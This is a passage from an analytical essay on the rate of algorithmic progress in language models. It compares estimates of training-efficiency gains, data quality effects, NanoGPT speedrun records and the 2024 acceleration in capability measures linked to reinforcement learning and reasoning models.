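| Halving every 8 months | 1.68x | 181x | 570,000x |
| 1.68x a year | 1.30x | 13x | 42,000x |

Four of Amodei's 1.2x multipliers every six months would be enough to match the top row, since $1.2^4$ is 2.07. Small errors in the rate also compound. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which over five years gives a gain of 4,100x at the fast end and 20x at the slow end.

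The large numbers in the last column measure effective compute, and the scaling law implies that models improve much more modestly. Pueyo (2026), in *The $100M Worker*, instead multiplies better chips, higher spending and better algorithms through to 2030 and expects intelligence to grow in proportion. Under the 2022 formula, five years of compute growth alone would leave 29% of today's reducible loss. Adding algorithmic progress would leave 13% at the 8-month rate and 10% at Amodei's rate. Algorithms make a large difference to loss too, but the choice between the two rates matters much less for loss than for effective compute.

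### Improvements from 2023 to 2026

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, so readers can check whether each half-year brought something new. The dates below are for the version of each method that became widely used, and some of the ideas are much older.

- **First half of 2023.** Google researchers published grouped-query attention in May. A model writing a reply stores data about every earlier token, and this can fill a chip's memory. The new design lets several parts of the network share one stored copy, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users. In June, Microsoft introduced phi-1, a small coding model trained on filtered code and machine-written textbooks. Each token taught it more, so it needed far fewer of them.
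- **Second half of 2023.** YaRN, a method for handling long texts, let developers train on short texts and then adapt the model in a brief extra run. DeepSeek later used it to go from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in just 2,000 training steps. In December, the French company Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through two of eight "experts" in each layer, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters work on any one token. Byrnes estimates that mixture-of-experts designs save a factor of two or three.
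- **First half of 2024.** DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention in May. It compresses the stored data about earlier tokens, which saves memory with less loss of quality than older methods. Around the same time, Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value. Models that read less junk need less text to reach a given score on tests of knowledge.
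- **Second half of 2024.** Keller Jordan and collaborators released Muon, a new optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how to adjust each parameter. Muon evens out the adjustments so that a few dominant patterns don't crowd out the rest, and the model learns more from each step. The reply to Byrnes puts the saving at about 2x. In December, DeepSeek-V3 pushed mixture-of-experts further, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.
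- **First half of 2025.** In January, DeepSeek published R1, with a recipe for RL on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The program replaces human judges, and scoring several attempts against one another removes the need for a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. In May, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel that RL in language models had "finally worked", though he thought this was proven only for mathematics and competitive programming.
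- **Second half of 2025.** Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. It had adapted Muon to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can force developers to repeat part of a run. It also had a language model rephrase some of the training text, which worked better than showing the original text again.
- **First half of 2026.** In January, Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source training program, matched GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. It combined many earlier improvements. Byrnes's rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving is 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from engineering. In June, Microsoft AI described an RL method that keeps improving a model over many thousands of steps, which avoids wasting compute on runs that stall.
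- **Second half of 2026.** Magic, an American start-up, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company credits tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. It also reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

The list supports the claim that every half-year brings something new, but it doesn't give a rate because the items save different resources. Grouped-query attention, for example, mostly reduces the resources needed to run a model, while Muon reduces those needed to train one. The comparison between the two Kimi models comes closer to a rate. The models came out at most 14 months apart, so a 2.5x gain between them means at least 2.2x a year, or about 1.5x per half-year.

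### Do the gains multiply?

The total gain depends heavily on whether improvements multiply or add. Forty improvements of 20% each, four per half-year for five years, make training about 1,470 times as efficient if they multiply, but only 9 times as efficient if each one adds 20% of the original efficiency.

Gains multiply when each method cuts the time of the whole training run by a fixed proportion, but many methods don't. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, can triple the speed of that step, but it doesn't speed up the rest of the run. Suppose attention takes 20% of the training time. Tripling its speed makes the whole run 15% faster, and tripling it again adds only another 5%. The reply to Byrnes makes this point even though it defends fast algorithmic progress overall.

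Distillation has a different limit, which is that the student needs a teacher that already has the ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But because of the need for a teacher, a developer can't count this 30-fold reduction toward the effective compute of a new frontier model. Amodei denies SemiAnalysis's report that Anthropic used a larger model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If he is right, that model's efficiency came from something other than distilling a larger model.

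Data can also be better partly because it favors the subjects a developer cares about most. Magic chose its training mix for coding and AI research and gave less weight to local news and sport. Its multipliers vary widely between subjects, so the 50-fold figure wouldn't apply to a model meant to be equally good at everything.

Even so, Magic's results are good evidence that many gains do combine, because the company measured complete recipes, not single methods. Its September 2026 recipe was 505 times as efficient as its recipe from late 2024. The first 24-fold gain brought Magic level with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the most efficient open model it compared. Magic couldn't have copied the remaining 21-fold gain from the open models' published methods.

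### Methods that fail at scale

Researchers try new ideas on small models first, because large runs are expensive. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Magic found the same, and also found that large models did no worse without some features that most language models have.

The company now tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at full size. It combines the changes it keeps in a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks, and in a full-scale run every few months. Such a developer has good reason to trust its multipliers, but a paper that reports a gain on one small model deserves much less trust. Some methods help more as models grow. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) attributes 91%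 of the gains it measured to just two such methods, which would leave little for the frequent small changes to explain.

Any list of improvements, including the one above, is also biased by hindsight. Skarupke says he covered only changes that he remembered and that reached released models. Nobody lists the methods that looked promising in early 2024 but failed, so every past half-year looks productive.

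The nanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by having volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on the same hardware. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites an estimate that training time has fallen about 700-fold since GPT-2, which is 2.5x a year or 1.6x per half-year. That is close to the 8-month rate, although it applies only to a tiny model.

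The record barely moved from January to August 2025, then improved regularly from September. During those eight months, DeepSeek published R1 and Moonshot released Kimi K2. So progress in one area of research can stall for more than half a year while other areas advance, and then resume.

### Could the supply run out?

Algorithmic progress has slowed in some other fields. Some programs for mixed-integer optimization, used for problems such as scheduling, once roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. But METR finds that Gurobi, a leading commercial one, became only about 1.4 times as fast over four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. In matrix multiplication theory, the best known exponent, which sets how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990 and has hardly changed since. The chess program Stockfish, however, has gained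 about 50 rating points a year from software alone since 2013, with no sign of slowing.

Improvements in data and learning algorithms have no obvious limit, unlike some other ways of making AI more efficient. Chips can't run at more than 100% of their peak speed. Developers have also saved memory and time by storing numbers less precisely, going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and in some models 4, but from 4 bits they can halve the size only twice more before each number is a single bit.

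Recent evidence suggests that the supply of algorithmic gains is holding up for now. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026 and saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years. If so, they have probably still missed some easy gains.

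### How long a flat stretch can last

A delay can hide progress only for about as long as the delay lasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained two to five months before its release in June 2024, according to Amodei's dates. Three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October were still unreleased when METR reported on the company in early November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the gap between training and release narrowed after GPT-4 as competition grew. Lags of this length can easily explain half a year without visible progress, but not two years, unless the delay between discovering a method and using it in training is much longer, as Brockman's remark suggests it sometimes is.

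Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Someone who watched only the base models would have seen little progress for nearly three years, or five or six half-years in a row, while the finished models became much more capable. Loss then fell sharply in 2026, so the flat stretch did not mean that pretraining had reached its limit.

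## How large algorithmic gains are and how far they depend on scale

Researchers have to infer the rate of algorithmic progress from models that differ in size, data and date all at once, because developers don't retrain each year's models with the previous year's methods. Their central estimates run from about 1.6x to 20x a year. Some of this spread is noise, but researchers also measure different things, and several of the estimates probably include gains that came from larger training runs or better data rather than new methods.

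### The baseline: a halving every eight months

Most discussions start from the 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which covered 2012 to 2023. They collected published results on three standard bodies of text, tested 25 more models themselves, and ended up with 231 models for which they knew the loss, size, training data and date. They then took the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues and added time to it:

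$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The new constants $a$ and $b$ set how fast each penalty shrinks over time when model size and data stay the same. The formula leaves out $E$, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

Under this formula, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by $e^{a/\alpha}$ and training tokens by $e^{b/\beta}$. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the gain in effective compute is the product of these two factors. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

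The team's preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best widens the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to yearly rates of 64x to 1.5x.

The interval is so wide partly because newer models usually also used more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether better methods or more compute improved them. The formula also wrongly assumes that everyone training models in a given year had equally good methods. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test using roughly a tenth of their compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much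 as nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The team warned against taking this literally, since their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so even on this estimate it accounted for most of the growth in effective compute.

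### Faster estimates from benchmark scores

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores in place of loss, and several find faster progress. The simplest method is to pick a capability level and measure how quickly the training compute used to reach it falls. In 2025, Aaron Scher used this method and found a median rate of 16x a year. His overall guess was 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, estimated algorithmic gains in three ways. Its main statistical model gave 6x a year, a simpler regression gave 20x, and direct comparisons between models gave about 10x. Whitfill and two co-authors used their own statistical model and got 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

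Direct comparisons can give badly wrong estimates of algorithmic gains when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This more likely reflects OpenAI having better methods than xAI that summer than a trend, which would mean a fivefold gain every month, or about 240-million-fold a year. Comparing models several years apart gives steadier results. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

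Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic gains across all training, including post-training, are 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he says this guess might change from day to day. He also finds it hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

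### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run

Other researchers estimate algorithmic gains from the price of using models. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the paper used only open models, which removes the effect of competition on prices, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3x a year.

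*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates algorithmic gains of 3.22x a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x. It notes that the estimate comes from a small group of open models over a short period.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling about 13-fold a year. For particular scores, it can fall much faster. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of at least 80-fold a year.

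Running costs can fall even when training becomes less efficient. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model an eighth of Chinchilla's size could match its loss if trained on about 14 times as much text. Training would take 1.8 times as much compute, but each answer would take only about an eighth as much. The same change would therefore count as an eightfold improvement in a study of running costs but as a step backwards in a study of training compute. Prices are even harder to interpret because they also depend on chips and profit margins.

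A commenter on Byrnes's essay disputed his view that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. The commenter argued that distillation should help only once, because after every company has adopted it, small models improve only as fast as the large models they are distilled from. Byrnes replied that distilling from a better large model improves a small model without making it bigger, so each new generation of large models lets a smaller model reach the old score. Both points can be true, in which case running costs keep falling only because large models keep improving.

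Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer ones are larger and reason for longer.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training to a given loss | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Scher, 2025 | Training to a given capability | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Training to a given capability | 6x | 2x to 50x |
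| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | Training to a given capability | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Running an open model, with cheaper chips divided out | 3x | 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Buying a given score | 13x | |

### Taking the inventions apart

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as what remains after accounting for compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried instead to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

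Their models were transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all of today's language models use. The team swapped activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization methods, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the move from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

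Adding rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) raises the total to about 76-fold. Epoch AI's figure is still about 290 times larger.

The team's explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so matching a transformer takes an increasingly large multiple of the transformer's compute. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a loss that small models reach easily and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves gives a 77-fold advantage at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

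Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data also saves more compute at larger scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. Following that advice wasted little compute in small runs, but at 2023 budgets it required about 3.7 times as much as necessary. All the changes that save the same proportion at any scale contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains from the transformer, the rebalancing and these other changes come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, down from 91% in an earlier version of the paper.

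These figures depend on extrapolating from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP, where a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the total. Researchers have also spent much less time tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The main conclusion, that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, is more robust than the total because it still held when the team varied the gap between the slopes by 25%.

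Another objection in the reply to Byrnes was that Gundlach's team tested about six inventions, while developers have produced more than 40. Gundlach answered that many of those, including Muon and RL, came after the period his team was studying. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it limits what we can infer from the result about progress since 2023.

It is also unclear how much of Epoch AI's 8-month figure comes from scale. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Epoch AI's data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets, so a statistical analysis can in principle separate better methods from more compute. Epoch AI's analysis may not have done so, since Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their formula in which the slopes changed over time, and these fitted the data about as well as the version they chose.

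### What happens if compute stops growing

Algorithmic gains that depend on scale keep growing only if training budgets do. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that receive no further algorithmic improvements. If developers increase training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical average, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM still rises by about 63% a year, because their advantage grows with scale.

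The same relationship implies that if compute only doubled each year, the gain over an LSTM would grow by about 27% a year. If compute stopped growing, the gain would stay at its current level. This source of apparent progress would then disappear, and only new inventions or better data could replace it.

Past gains were also larger for developers with larger compute budgets. A developer who had trained models with 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the period would have gained about 20-fold from better algorithms by 2023, or 1.3x a year. Developers at the frontier gained 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year, from the same inventions.

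Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The models in the example are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so their algorithmic progress is zero by that comparison. The transformer is the better baseline for forecasting, because no frontier developer would otherwise be training LSTMs. The 2022 scaling law also describes transformers, so it already includes their advantage over LSTMs. Adding the full historical rate of algorithmic progress to that law, as in the earlier five-year projections, may count part of the gain twice.

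A halt in compute growth could also slow the search for new methods. A design that outperforms others only in very large runs looks unpromising in a small experiment, and researchers without the budget for a larger test would probably discard it.

### How much is better data?

Scale cannot explain all of the progress either. Ho notes that models improved quickly in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier reason. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the broader argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. As Ho summarizes it, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

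Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with different combinations of training recipes and datasets. They used one published recipe and one public dataset for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, with recipes ranging from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

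Using both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also found a combined gain of about a third of the product of the separate gains. These results are evidence against the simplest form of the claim that gains multiply, but they don't affect figures such as Magic's, which come from testing whole recipes.

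Patel and Han doubt that their 12-fold figure would hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training text carefully. A large model can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering would force its developers to repeat the same text many times. The 3.7-fold figure may also understate the value of newer recipes, because many of their changes keep very large runs from failing and do nothing for small ones. Most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how far developers can filter a fixed collection.

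The choice of test matters as well. The Pile, a diverse dataset that includes legal opinions and patents, did worse in their experiment than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of coding or legal knowledge might have ranked the datasets differently.

Gundlach doubts that most progress comes from data. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), he examines Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, which matched the largest original model on a common-sense test with less than a third as much text. But OpenAI had probably shown GPT-2 the same text about ten times, whereas the reproductions mostly used fresh text. Part of the saving therefore came from how the data was used rather than from its quality. Gundlach suspects that quality alone contributed 2x to 4x, though he thinks the case for data is stronger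 on specialized tests such as advanced mathematics.

Better data is also a more plausible explanation for the later estimates than for the 2024 baseline. Byrnes points out that Epoch AI's original study measured loss on fixed bodies of text, and training data chosen to help with science questions or coding would barely reduce that loss. Benchmark scores are much more sensitive to such choices, which may be one reason the benchmark studies found faster progress.

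### Five things under one name

Byrnes thinks that much of the disagreement comes from using one term for very different kinds of change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides them into five groups:

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts | Probably less than 10x since 2018, apart from a well-tuned transformer itself |
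| Handling longer texts | Multi-head latent attention, YaRN | Very important, but he gives no figure |
| Engineering for particular chips | FlashAttention, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, then a ceiling |
| Better data | Work by paid experts, distillation | Important, but he gives no figure for training |
| New abilities | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, use of images | Not measurable as efficiency |

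Byrnes's figure for the first group works out to about 30% a year, far below the 8-month rate. He leaves forecasting to others, but one commenter on his essay thought that separating the kinds of change was important for predicting when the trends will shift.

Other commenters disputed how Byrnes categorized the gains. One argued that RL should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. The commenter also pointed out that better algorithms produce better machine-generated data, as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games against itself. Data for RL would also be useless to a developer that had not yet invented the training method. If so, progress can't always be divided between data and algorithms.

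The reply to Byrnes cited Gopher's tenfold advantage over newer models as evidence of a large gain without distillation or machine-written data. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books as was available for the other models. Either the books or DeepMind's unpublished methods could explain the result, and outsiders can't tell which.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

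The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much cleaner record, because every entry includes its code and the training text stays the same. Entrants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

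METR (2026) sorted all 77 records by how original the idea was and where it came from, with help from an AI coding agent. Techniques that contestants copied from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Fairly simple changes accounted for a speedup of about 21 times. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released software library.

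A 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to 6.5x a year, but that rate is a poor guide to the pace of research because the contestants started with a design close to GPT-2's and spent the first months catching up with already published work. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6x a year, or about 2.2x with a rough allowance for better data. The earlier figure of 2.5x a year also includes savings from running the same chips faster.

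The returns fell sharply once contestants had used up the easy ideas. The first 18 improvements cut the training time by an average of 14% each, and the next 63, up to April 2026, by about 1.3% each. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that the cost of the human labor needed for each 1% gain rose from about $200 to $2,500.

But this happened mostly in a single step at around record 19, when contestants ran short of techniques to copy and had to invent more of their own. METR finds that each 1% improvement since then has still taken roughly 16 hours of work, even as the training time has more than halved again. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contestants and an AI model's guesses about how long each change took. One of the contestants said that good ideas were becoming harder to find, but that better tools and intuition had made up for it.

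The contest is weaker evidence about frontier models. It fixes the size of the model, so it can't measure gains that grow with scale, which may have been the largest historically. It covers only pretraining, and the list of records leaves out failed attempts. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said some of the winning tricks probably won't work in larger models. Others clearly do work at larger scale, including the optimizer Muon, which came out of the contest. When contestants applied their methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller.

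Gundlach also compared the speedrun with his team's ablation experiments. For models of about this size, the experiments imply a gain of 1.58x a year, almost the same as the speedrun's 1.61x. He calls the match "suspiciously close". The yearly rates may agree partly by luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun 6.77x.

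### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Many of these estimates are weak because outsiders rarely learn how much compute a frontier company used. Anthropic disclosed some of this information in December 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that, according to Kaplan's post on measuring capabilities, most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

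That ceiling is low compared with earlier plans. A GPT-5 scaled like its predecessors would have needed about ten times as much. Anthropic had also expected to exceed this level. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note from the company saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

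Suppose that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an illustrative figure. At the industry's average growth rate of fivefold a year, its successors would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP within nine months. Most of the 2026 models stayed below that level, so their training compute probably grew more slowly than average. If they still improved at close to the usual pace, something other than growth in training compute must have made up the difference.

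It probably didn't come from the kind of gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, because that kind barely grows when compute barely grows. Better data, RL and newly invented methods are more plausible sources. The disclosure therefore suggests that scale-dependence, however important it was in the past, doesn't strictly limit progress at a given budget.

However, Kaplan's statement covers most models, and companies release more small and medium-sized models than flagships, so Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 could have used well over 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting it. Smaller Claude models may also have learned from larger ones, in which case their own training compute leaves out some of the compute needed to create them. It also leaves out the many experiments that come before a final run.

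Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who also thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. They concluded that pretraining loss would be a better basis than compute for any agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

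## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning gave a one-time boost

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the likelier reasons that Anthropic's models kept improving while their training compute stayed modest. It became important quite suddenly in 2024, when the main measures of capability began to rise faster around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Some researchers expect this faster pace to end, because companies had been spending so little on RL that they could multiply it many times at almost no extra cost, which they can do only once.

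### The 2024 trend break

Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Reasoning models can't have caused a break in April 2024, because o1-preview came out five months later. They may still have caused the acceleration, since a sudden jump in scores can make the break appear earlier than it was. Suppose scores rise with slope $a$, jump by $J$ points when reasoning models arrive, and then rise with a steeper slope $b$. If a researcher fits two connected straight lines to these scores, the lines will meet roughly $J/(b-a)$ years before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a 3-point jump makes the break appear five months early.

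Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. That works out to a doubling every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and every 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5. Lee warns against reading much into any single estimate. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the low end of that interval and under six weeks at the high end.

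Epoch AI examined the acceleration more carefully in an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The choice of models can make progress falsely appear to accelerate, so the team prepared four versions of each dataset. One used only models that set a record on release, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth was a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The smooth series matters because companies now release models more often, and frequent small steps can look like faster progress. The team reached the same conclusions with all four versions.

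The team then fitted eight curves to each dataset, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. They fitted it to the early data, compared its predictions with the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the next six months.

A single straight line fit the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index poorly from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. The higher start is a one-time boost by definition, but the steeper slope is disputed because it could reflect either a lasting improvement in how companies develop models or a few years of catching up in RL spending.

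Epoch AI's data can't settle whether the boost was one-time. Several curves that keep bending upward also predicted individual measures well, and they imply very different future progress than a pair of straight lines does. The timing doesn't identify a cause either, because reasoning models differed from their predecessors in several ways at once.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their RL on such conditions. If so, this exception supports the idea that RL caused the acceleration elsewhere. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

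The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both, which makes them easy to use for RL, and companies have worked hard on them. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Because the three measures overlap, their results are also not fully independent evidence of a speed-up.

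### Higher scores without better pretraining

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from inside the companies. In his December 2026 post, Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the figures:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
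|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. At the pre-2024 pace of about 8 points a year, that gain would have taken nearly three years. The nearly equal losses suggest that o1 used GPT-4o's base model or one just as good, so nearly all of its gain must have come from later stages.

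GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI spent its extra compute on pretraining and did not make it a reasoning model. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. OpenAI got more than twice that gain by adding RL and reasoning to a base model about as good as GPT-4o's. Part of GPT-4.5's gain probably came from better post-training, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pretraining.

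The Claude models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The upgrade to 3.6 added 2.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, added another 7.6, so most of the improvement came with the change to reasoning.

Kaplan published these figures to argue that companies should not use pretraining loss alone to limit the pace of AI development. A cap on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. He therefore had a reason to choose striking examples, but the pattern is too large and consistent for that to matter much.

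These figures don't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But o3 also writes far more before answering than GPT-4o does, which adds to the cost of every question. Whether the boost can continue depends partly on how much each contributed.

### Ord's case that cheap RL is ending

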